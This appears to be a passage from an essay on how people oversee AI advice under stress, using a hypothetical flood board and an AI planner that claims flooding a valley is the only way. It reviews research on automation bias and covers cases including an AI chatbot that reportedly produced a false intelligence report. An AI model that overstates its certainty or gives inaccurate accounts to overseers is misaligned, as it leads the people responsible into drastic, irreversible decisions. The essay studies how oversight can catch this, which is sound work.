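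Closeness to the threshold has better support, at least for boldness. Someone just above it has good reason to stick with a steady option, and an observer could easily mistake that caution for rigidity. Lim and colleagues add that the choice matters less farther from the threshold. If an animal needs 1 unit of food and two options both yield 1.1 on average, a fixed option always keeps it alive, while one with a standard deviation of 0.33 does so only about 62% of the time. If both yield 2.3 on average, the variable option is almost as safe. Animals far from the threshold would therefore lose little by ignoring the energy budget rule, which may explain some of the failed tests.

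On this explanation, a small change in the planner's estimate could reverse the board's decision. The board plays safe if the planner predicts that the evacuation will narrowly succeed, and gambles if the planner predicts a narrow failure. The proposal's newness may not deter a board that thinks it is below the threshold. Du Buisson de Courson cites experiments in which people in that position more readily accepted options with unknown risks. But the closeness of the options can't explain why threatened groups used less information in the Tycoon game. Information is especially valuable when options are close, so a rational group would want more of it.

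Rigidity could itself produce a drastic action if that action is familiar. An army that has trained for years to bomb cities may bomb one because that is its dominant response, whether or not the bombing will help. The flood board has never flooded a valley, so rigidity should make it refuse, which would be wrong if the planner is right. But the board has followed the planner's advice twice. If following that advice is its best-learned response, rigidity would instead lead it to approve the flooding.

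An experiment could separate the effects of these habits. Researchers could train some groups to use the drastic action and others to use a different one, and give half of each a record of following an AI adviser. The adviser would then propose the drastic action while the groups were under threat. If familiarity with the action matters most, groups trained to use it should approve it more often. If the habit of following the adviser matters most, groups with that record should approve the action more often, even if they have never used it.

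A board could also be first rigid and then bold. Under threat, it might listen to fewer people, never hear about the farm track and conclude that an evacuation can't work. Wrongly believing it was below the threshold, it would then have a sensible reason to gamble on flooding the valley. The Tycoon game supports the first step, and the experiments with apple trees support the second. But the students in those experiments could see every tree, so they could not have missed a better option by failing to look for it.

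## How stress and deadlines shorten the list of options

The flood board may come to believe, without hearing a good argument for it, that only flooding the valley can save the town. If nobody looks for another option, the members may take the lack of a rival plan as support for the planner's claim.

Failing to find an alternative is stronger evidence that none exists when the search was thorough. In the earlier example, there was still a 72% chance that an alternative existed after a planner prone to false reports had reported "only way". Suppose a thorough search finds an existing alternative 80% of the time, and a hurried search 30% of the time. The board should lower the 72% to 34% if a thorough search finds nothing, but only to 64% if a hurried search finds nothing.

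Approving an AI's proposal can still be right after a poor search for alternatives, because people can only choose among the options they have found. The avoidable mistake is to stop searching while there is still time.

### Answering too early

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether stress makes people choose before they have seen all their options. He had 101 students solve multiple-choice problems on a computer with no time limit. Some worked under the threat of electric shocks they could control, some under the threat of shocks they could not control, and the rest under no threat.

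Students in both threatened groups were more likely to answer before considering every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was also related to whether they answered correctly.

Stress may therefore shorten a search even when there is plenty of time, so another hour might not be enough to make the flood board look further. But Keinan's students only had to read a complete list of options, whereas the board has to think of its own. Thinking of options is probably harder under stress, though his experiment did not test this.

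Later research doesn't support the broader idea that stress makes people reckless. In 2016 Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand pooled 32 datasets with 1,829 participants and found that stress made decisions under uncertainty riskier and worse by only 0.17 standard deviations on average. The harm appeared in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and there was almost no effect in the others. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) tested 120 people on two days, using a standard stress procedure in which people hold a hand or arm in ice-cold water, and found that stress did not change their choices between gambles. Stress also doesn't seem to make people impatient for money. In *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments on choosing between a small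 reward now and a larger one later, and found no effect.

Participants in these money tasks could see every option, so the results provide little evidence on whether stressed people look for more. Another 2016 meta-analysis, by Grant Shields and colleagues, is more relevant to the board's problem. It found that acute stress impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking about a task. A board member would need both to think of a second plan while listening to a briefing on the first. There is still little direct evidence on how stress affects the search for options, and much of the argument depends on Keinan's experiment and a few like it.

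### Hypervigilance

Irving Janis and Leon Mann proposed an explanation for hasty searches in their 1977 book *Decision Making*. In their model, how people handle a hard choice depends on their answers to four questions:

1. Are there serious risks if I carry on as I am?
2. Are there serious risks if I change course?
3. Can I realistically hope to find something better?
4. Is there enough time to look for it?

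People who answer yes to all four questions search carefully. Those who answer yes to the first three but think there is too little time become hypervigilant, which is close to panic. They search frantically, pay attention to every alarm and seize on the first option that promises quick relief.

Someone who sees serious risks either way and has no hope of finding a better option is likely to avoid the problem. They put off the decision, pass it to someone else, or talk themselves into the least bad option. Janis and Mann called this defensive avoidance.

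The planner's message could produce either reaction. A member who believes the three-hour deadline but doubts that flooding is the only way may search in a panic. A member who believes there is no other way has no reason to search, and may be relieved to let the planner decide. More time might calm the first member, but it would do little for the second without some reason to think an alternative exists. Avoiding the decision can also lead the board to refuse wrongly, since the flooding can't go ahead without its approval.

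The model has had mixed results in tests. It predicts that people think most carefully under moderate stress, and less carefully when stress is low or high. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives from 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or planned to. Of four measures of careful thinking, only the number of alternatives considered followed the predicted pattern, and only weakly. Planning a plant is rarely as frightening as facing a flood, so few of the executives may have been under extreme stress.

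A hurried search isn't always worse. In a 1997 study by Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas, US Navy personnel who used a quick, selective method on a simulated naval task performed better than those who reviewed everything systematically. Information may have arrived too fast for a full review to be practical.

### Decisions with one option

Organisations often consider only one option even when nobody is frightened. The management researcher Paul Nutt spent decades reconstructing how organisations made important decisions. As Chip and Dan Heath recount in *Decisive* (2013), Nutt found that only 29% of 168 decisions involved more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to do a single thing failed 52% of the time in the long run, compared with 32% of those with two or more alternatives.

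That gap does not prove that a second option prevents failure, because organisations with more time, money or skill may be more likely both to develop two plans and to succeed. Nutt also judged success largely by whether an organisation adopted a decision and kept to it, and organisations can keep to bad decisions. The 29% figure is more useful to the flood board. If most decisions in its members' working lives have involved a single proposal, another single proposal will not seem odd to them.

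People also tend to forget a plan's opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the resources the plan would take. In a 2009 experiment by Shane Frederick and colleagues, 150 people imagined being able to buy a video for $14.99. When the options were to buy it or not buy it, 75% chose to buy. When the second option also mentioned keeping the $14.99 for other purchases, only 55% did, although everyone presumably knew they would keep any money they didn't spend.

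Other researchers have replicated the finding. In 2018, Arnoud Plantinga and colleagues reported five experiments with 2,325 participants, in which a reminder reduced willingness to buy about equally among people with high and low incomes. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Adam Maguire and colleagues estimated the average effect at about 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the video experiment. The tendency appears real but small, at least for purchases.

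Flooding the valley would also occupy a crew, who can't knock on doors in the town while they're driving to the floodgate. If the planner's screen offers only "approve" and "decline", it doesn't show the board what else that crew could do, or how many people in the town might die if the board declines.

A group may discard an option early even after someone has mentioned it. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, suggest that decision-makers first screen the options and then choose among those left. A board that first screens out any plan in which someone in the town is sure to die could discard a good evacuation plan without comparing it with flooding.

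### Playing president for fifteen minutes

Political scientist Sharon Weiner and nuclear weapons researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation that puts people in a position much like the flood board's. For *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025), they recorded what participants did as US president during an apparent nuclear attack, then interviewed them. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which collaborated on the project, the participants were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, and the team collected the data from September to December 2021.

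Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes trying the simulation as a reporter. A siren sounded, and an officer led him to an underground room where he learned that 299 Russian missiles were probably heading for the United States and would kill an estimated 2 million people. If he didn't decide before a clock ran out, a general told him, the country would lose all its land-based missiles. A military aide then laid out three options:

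| Option | Main targets | Estimated deaths in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos, major submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | A wider set of nuclear forces | 10–25 million |
| Broadest strike | Also war industries and the Russian leadership | 30–45 million |

None of the three options was to wait. Borger eventually came up with a fourth, which was to order an attack only if the first missiles landed and proved to be real. It had taken him several minutes to realise that, as president, he could have the siren turned off.

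Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, often escalating the conflict, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Riles does not give the number of participants, so the margin of error is unknown. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond", which suggests an even higher share among participants up to then. Weiner thought some people picked an option just to get the experience over with.

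These results show that people often choose an option from a menu even when they are free to refuse them all, but not how much the menu influenced that choice. Participants might have launched because of the siren or the clock, because they believed a president must retaliate, or because they knew nobody would really die. To isolate the menu's effect, researchers would have to put a second group through the same crisis with "do not launch" listed beside the strikes.

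Weiner later made this comparison in a survey experiment, without the virtual bunker. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people chose not to launch when the menu listed that option. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. Weiner infers that, without the listing, these people would have wanted to refuse but not thought to ask for another option. They might instead have taken the listing as a sign that advisers considered restraint acceptable.

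Adding options can also make a drastic action more acceptable. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), 2,957 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They chose between continuing the war and launching a nuclear strike that would end it sooner. Half were told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half were told 2 million. Later, everyone chose again with both strikes as options.

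| Strike on the first menu | Chose it at first | Chose either strike on the second menu |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

The rise from 27.6% to 40.0% may reflect a consistent view, since someone could refuse to kill 2 million civilians to protect American troops but agree to kill 100,000. The difference between the two groups on the second menu is harder to defend. Both groups now had the same three options, but the people who had started with the deadlier strike were more likely to choose a nuclear attack. With nearly 1,500 people in each group, chance is an unlikely explanation.

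A flood board that has just rejected a plan to flood the whole valley might welcome a plan to flood half of it, because half looks mild by comparison. The board would still need to compare the smaller flood with evacuation. A longer list helps only if it includes the options worth comparing, and that depends on how the board reviews proposals.

### Groupthink

A five-member board can think of fewer options than one president would, if Janis's 1972 argument about groups is right. He described a problem he called groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He thought it most likely when the group was under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who made their preference known.

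Janis drew the theory from famous failures of US foreign policy, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. He already knew that these decisions had failed, which makes it easy to find faults in the discussions that led to them. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full theory. Experiments had usually tested only parts of it, and close-knit groups did not reliably make worse decisions.

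The part about leaders has better support. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions than teams whose leaders stated their own preference early. How close-knit the teams were made no clear difference. For the flood board, the chair speaking first is therefore probably a bigger concern than friendship among the members.

Even a chair who speaks last can't draw out information that nobody in the room has. *How Do Groups React to Unexpected Threats?* (Choi, Sung and Kim, 2010) surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large Korean companies about a recent crisis. Contact with people outside the team was more strongly related to how well the team had coped than anything it did internally. The employees were describing business problems from memory, and those who remembered coping well may also have remembered more outside help. But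 a bus driver or a farmer in the valley may well know of the option the flood board is missing, and the members could argue all afternoon without learning of it.

### When the first idea is good enough

The psychologist Gary Klein found that experts under pressure often decide well without a list of options. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions. The commanders seldom compared options side by side. They usually recognised the type of fire, thought of a response that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the plan or moved on to another.

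Later research supports the idea that an expert's first thought is often a good one. In a 2003 study by Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab, handball players watched scenes from a game, and the first moves they thought of tended to be better than later ones. Generating more options gave them more chances to pick a worse one. Klein's evidence is less direct, since commanders recalling a fire may forget options they considered and dropped.

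This kind of intuition has to be learned. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, long the more sceptical of the two about expert judgement, agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation offers reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback on which judgements were right. Confidence is not enough, because people without that experience can feel just as sure.

The decision to flood an inhabited valley doesn't meet these conditions. No member of the board has made it before, and making it once would teach them little. If they flood the valley and the town survives, they may never find out whether the levee would have held or the buses would have got through. The first option also came from the planner, so the board can't count it as the product of its own experience. (How deadlines affect people's reliance on a machine is a separate question.)

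Parts of the emergency may be familiar, however. An engineer who has inspected levees through twenty high-water seasons has seen many leaks and learned which ones get worse. If that engineer sees muddy water bubbling up behind the levee and expects the levee to fail within the hour, the board could make a fatal mistake by waiting for more options. But if the same engineer says buses could never get out by the farm track, the board should ask someone who has driven it.

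## How people treat machine advice when lives are at stake

The flood board can ask a levee engineer what she saw and a bus driver when he last used the farm track, but it gets only a forecast and a recommendation from the AI planner. The members have to decide how far to shift their own views towards the planner's. Experimenters can measure this shift by asking people for a judgement, showing them a machine's advice and letting them change their minds.

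### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet classified ten aircraft under a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, cadets could find the right answer by looking carefully.

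After most first answers, the cadet received a recommendation and could keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether it was right. In a control condition, the cadet received no recommendation. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

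Both groups sometimes showed automation bias, relying on the machine more than they should have. After adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time (95% CI 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3). The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as large because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

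The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of these rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate the aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer had not rejected any advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how often people accept bad advice than of how often they reject good advice.

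It is less clear why the cadets did better. The gap between them and the public remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so the public's greater reason to take advice doesn't fully explain it. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%), while the public's rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain this. The three years between the surveys could also have mattered, because people became much more familiar with AI in that time.

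Each group reacted to an AI much as it did to a human analyst, so some apparent trust in machines may be trust in advice from any source.

### Advice against the clock

A deadline ought to make advice more attractive, since it leaves less time to work out an answer alone. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they did it again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. On both occasions, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

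The researchers measured reliance on the AI as

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's first estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the expert's final one. An expert who first put the figure at 30%, saw the AI's 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. Ignoring the AI scores 0 and adopting its figure scores 1.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.017). The formula's weakness is that it counts any change of mind as reliance, including a random one or a move away from the AI's figure. But a second analysis, which separated the AI's influence from that of the expert's own first estimate, also found more reliance on the AI under the countdown. The weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

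Relying on the AI more was not obviously a mistake, because the AI helped. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

| | Expert alone | Expert with AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI seemed to help more under the countdown, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), an expert moved from the right side of a medically important 25% threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong figure from the AI. In 29 cases, a correct figure from the AI corrected an expert's mistake.

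Each condition had 19 harmful changes, so the countdown did not make them more frequent. It may have made them worse, since their average error was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases.

For the flood board, the deadline may matter less than the reliance people show without one. Suppose a member gives the evacuation a 75% chance of working, and the planner claims that flooding the valley is the only way, which implies the evacuation has no chance. The member's estimate would fall to 39% with a reliance of 0.48 and to about 35% with 0.54. Under the doubtful forecast, the board should refuse to flood the valley as long as the evacuation has more than a 74% chance of working. Either level of reliance would turn a refusal into an approval, so removing the deadline would not have changed the decision.

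Whether deadlines generally increase reliance is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which time pressure made people depend more on automation and another in which it made them depend less. In their own data, each step up a four-step scale of years in the profession was associated with a 0.06 fall in reliance, the same amount that the countdown added. An experienced flood engineer may therefore rely less on an AI's advice than a new board member would, at least on questions within the engineer's experience.

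### Worthless advice, widely followed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online, in which participants played drone operators and received worthless advice from a robot. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to recall which mark it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

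The experimenters warned participants that mistakes could kill children. They also explained in the introduction that the robot could be wrong and that the decision was the participant's. They did not tell participants that the robot agreed or disagreed at random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
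| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The 41.3% accuracy is worse than tossing a coin, even though the robot's advice was random, because the online participants' initial answers were right 65% of the time. When the robot contradicted them, it was therefore wrong about 65% of the time, and anyone who always gave way would have been right in only 35% of those cases.

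Participants had some reason to defer to the robot, because they were unsure of their own answers. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, and those who reversed an answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. It is sensible for an unsure person to defer to a good adviser, but participants were wrong to assume that the robot was one. They rated it as highly intelligent, although nothing it had done in the task gave them grounds to, and those who rated it highest were the most likely to follow it. A human shape made little difference. Participants reversed 65.1% of their answers when a plain machine showed its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a humanoid on screen.

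People gave way far more often in the drone experiment than in the aircraft experiment. Part of the gap comes from how the rounds were counted, because Kahn and colleagues appear to have included those in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. The tasks also differed. Cadets in the easier rounds could check the advice against the picture and a guide, while the drone operators had only a fading memory to check it against. A flood board told that a proposal is the only way is closer to the drone operators' position, since it has no picture that could confirm that no other option exists.

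More reassuringly, participants who had first identified a target as civilian were less likely to reverse their answer than those who had identified an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If overseers share this reluctance, they may be harder for a planner to talk into a drastic action than out of one. That would protect against wrongful approval but make wrongful refusal more likely.

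In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues, including Alan Wagner, who later worked on the drone study, tested whether people would follow a robot in what looked like a real emergency. The robot first led 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room, taking a roundabout route with half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot was pointing to a back exit. All 26 followed it, although they could have left by the marked door they had come in through.

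Following the robot wasn't clearly wrong, since a machine labelled as an emergency guide might well direct people to a better way out. Participants' behaviour in a small follow-up is harder to excuse. The robot pointed into a dark room with furniture across the doorway, and two of the six people tested went in. Two more stood beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and only two left the way they had come.

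The participants who had just watched the robot blunder still followed it, whereas those in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's experiments abandoned a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Robinette's team had also found that people stopped trusting a robot that failed them in computer simulations without a realistic emergency. Perhaps smoke and an alarm make people want a guide badly enough to forgive its mistakes. If so, the flood board's anger over last week's postponement may fade once the river starts rising. But a study of 26 people in one building is weak evidence for that, and the flaw they saw was a harmless detour.

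### What the experiments leave out

The flood board's position is hard because its overseers are committed to particular people, those people's survival is threatened, and the AI's proposal is presented as the only way to save them. None of these experiments combined all three conditions. The cadets were committed to their profession but had no one to protect. The drone operators were protecting imaginary lives, and the people in the smoky corridor had only their own lives at stake.

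The experiments also gave people little chance to build up a history with the adviser, whereas the flood board has one. A long record of good advice may make matters worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, probably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. That can be sensible if checking takes time and seldom finds an error, but it leaves them exposed if the system is wrong when the stakes are highest.

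Real emergencies supply the commitment and the danger, though nobody can run them again with one factor changed.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Tensions were high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

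A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to decide whether to retaliate. About five minutes after the first alarm, Petrov reported that it was false. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

In later interviews, Petrov explained that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and that ground radar showed nothing. He still put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty.

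Even at those odds, Petrov had reason to call the alarm false, because confirming a false alarm would have been a graver mistake than dismissing a real attack. If he dismissed a real attack, ground radar would pick up the missiles some minutes later and his country would lose part of its time to respond, whereas confirming a false alarm might help to start a nuclear war. The flood board's choice about whether to wait for an inspection likewise had a short delay on one side and an irreversible harm on the other.

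His reasoning could still have misled him. An attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and the radar could not yet have detected missiles below the horizon. The outcome alone doesn't show that his reasons were good, but they were at least about the evidence, and they drew on things he knew that the computer did not take into account.

Retellings have also exaggerated the story. Most of it comes from Petrov himself, and he had no authority to launch anything. He reported to superiors who would have looked for confirmation from elsewhere, as the Russian government pointed out in 2006. It argued that no single person could have started or prevented a war. Petrov's role was closer to that of the engineer who advises the flood board than to that of the board, but an adviser who calls an alarm real can still put great pressure on the people who decide.

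### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian warplanes also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an attacking F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered them to fire, and two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the civilian airliner climbing and sending out a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. Kahn and colleagues present the incident as a case of misplaced distrust, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. But identifying the type of aircraft was the crew's job, and Aegis gave the captain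 no conclusion to reject.

The investigators thought the military code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground, which an operator picked up because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield after the airliner took off. They had no similar explanation for the altitude, and concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. After deciding that the aircraft was an F-14, at least one crew member apparently interpreted later readings to fit that belief.

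The crew's mistake may have had a more mechanical cause. In a 2001 article on data quality, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma describe how the airliner's track number changed as ships shared data, and how its old number passed to a US Navy aircraft that was descending far away. Someone who asked the computer about the old number would have received accurate figures for the wrong plane. If that happened, nobody distorted anything, and the crew's mistake was to trust the answer without noticing that the number they had asked about now belonged to another aircraft.

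Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire, and the gunboats took up much of his attention. He knew that F-14s had recently arrived at Bandar Abbas and that an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors aboard the USS Stark a year earlier. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. But one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had judged it not to be a threat.

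The Navy concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given what his crew told him. That information may have justified firing, but the data in his ship's computers did not, so whether this was a wrongful approval depends on which of the two he is judged by. The flood board could face the same question if the planner's database held a record of the farm track that never appeared on the screen. After the shooting, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, recommended work on the Aegis displays so that commanders could see vital data such as altitude without hunting for it.

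A more recent accident involved too much faith in identification equipment. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet returning to its carrier. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived.

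Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the network that shares aircraft positions among US forces had failed for about three hours that evening, and two friendly jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators pointed to an "expectation and false belief" that this network and the equipment for telling friend from foe were working. Observers on the ship thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. In both accidents the crew mistook an aircraft for an attacker, in this case because they overestimated the quality of their data and in the other despite having good data.

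### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.

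The intelligence report was wrong. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had questioned an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

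This second step may have done as much harm as the first. An officer who sees a chatbot's answer can remember that chatbots make things up, but the officers who received this report saw a familiar military format and apparently didn't know at first that a machine had interpreted the manifest. Training people to be wary of AI advice does little good if the advice looks like a colleague's work. The flood board would have the same problem if a town engineer pasted the planner's forecast into an official memo.

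Officials examined the underlying intelligence only just before the planned boarding of a ship, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped to produce the report and that the report was wrong about the cargo, so they called off the operation. One source described the report as "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war". The ship's movements may have set a deadline, but Schuler does not mention one.

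Sending up aircraft before checking the report may have been reasonable. If the report had been true, the ship might have got away while analysts argued, and preparations are easier to reverse than a boarding. The danger was that preparations make an operation harder to stop, and the check came so late that someone could easily have skipped it. Schuler adds that the US military has no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

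All the evidence for this comes from four anonymous sources, whose claims every other account repeats. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds for believing that the US strike was a war crime. The United States had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September.

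The best-supported part of the explanation has little to do with AI. In March, Military Times relayed a CNN report that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from old intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated to show the school. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a fuller account based on US media reports about the Pentagon's investigation. The target had been a military facility years before. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

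What AI contributed to this strike is less certain:

| Question | What people have reported | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system, propose the school? | Bloomberg reported that it recommended the site | The Pentagon has not published its inquiry |
| Did a person make the final decision? | David Petraeus, a retired general, believes so | Whether that person checked what the building was |
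| Did staff rely on AI too much? | Investigators reportedly thought so | How much this mattered beside the old data |
| Should Maven have caught the error? | Some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated information | Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that this was its responsibility |

Some coverage has gone further than the evidence. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI as a cause, but the article, which draws on Bloomberg's investigation, lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts alongside overreliance on AI.

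If the reports are correct, Central Command's staff made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. But if Maven would have given no warning whether the record was a month old or ten years old, the lack of one was not evidence that the record was current. The flood board should likewise find out whether the planner can detect an out-of-date road map before relying on the absence of an alert.

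It isn't known how long anyone spent on this target. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure overstates how rushed the work was, because many teams worked at once and could have prepared targets beforehand. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Maven project, argues in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also says the targeting profession had declined over two decades, to the point where in 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A command that lacks trained people has more reason to rely on software and is less able to check it.

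The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new checks use sources such as fresh satellite images or the analysts' forgotten note from 2019, but checking only the same database would repeat the same mistake.

### Distrust, caution and fear

People often assume that distrusting a machine makes overseers cautious. The four cases don't support that.

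| Case | Was the machine's output right? | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | No | Rejected it | No retaliation |
| Vincennes | Yes, on altitude and code | Misread or overlooked it | 290 deaths |
| Chinese ship | No | Prepared to act on it | Boarding called off |
| Minab | No, if Maven recommended the site | Apparently acted on it | 157 deaths, by the UN mission's count |

Petrov's distrust of the computer prevented a possible disaster, but the crew of the Vincennes would have avoided shooting down Flight 655 if they had paid closer attention to theirs. An instruction to be more sceptical of machines would have helped at Minab and might have done nothing for Flight 655. More direct evidence was available in every case, such as ground radar, the altitude readout, the intelligence on the ship's cargo or a recent photograph of the school, and looking at it would have helped.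 Petrov consulted it at once, the officials dealing with the Chinese ship consulted it at the last moment, and the others either didn't look or misread what they saw.

The threat seems to have influenced how people aboard the Vincennes read the evidence, and perhaps also how people reacted to the ship supposedly carrying nuclear cargo. Petrov had as much reason for fear as anyone, but the threat did not determine his decision. The reports on Minab point to haste and old data, and they don't show that the staff were afraid.

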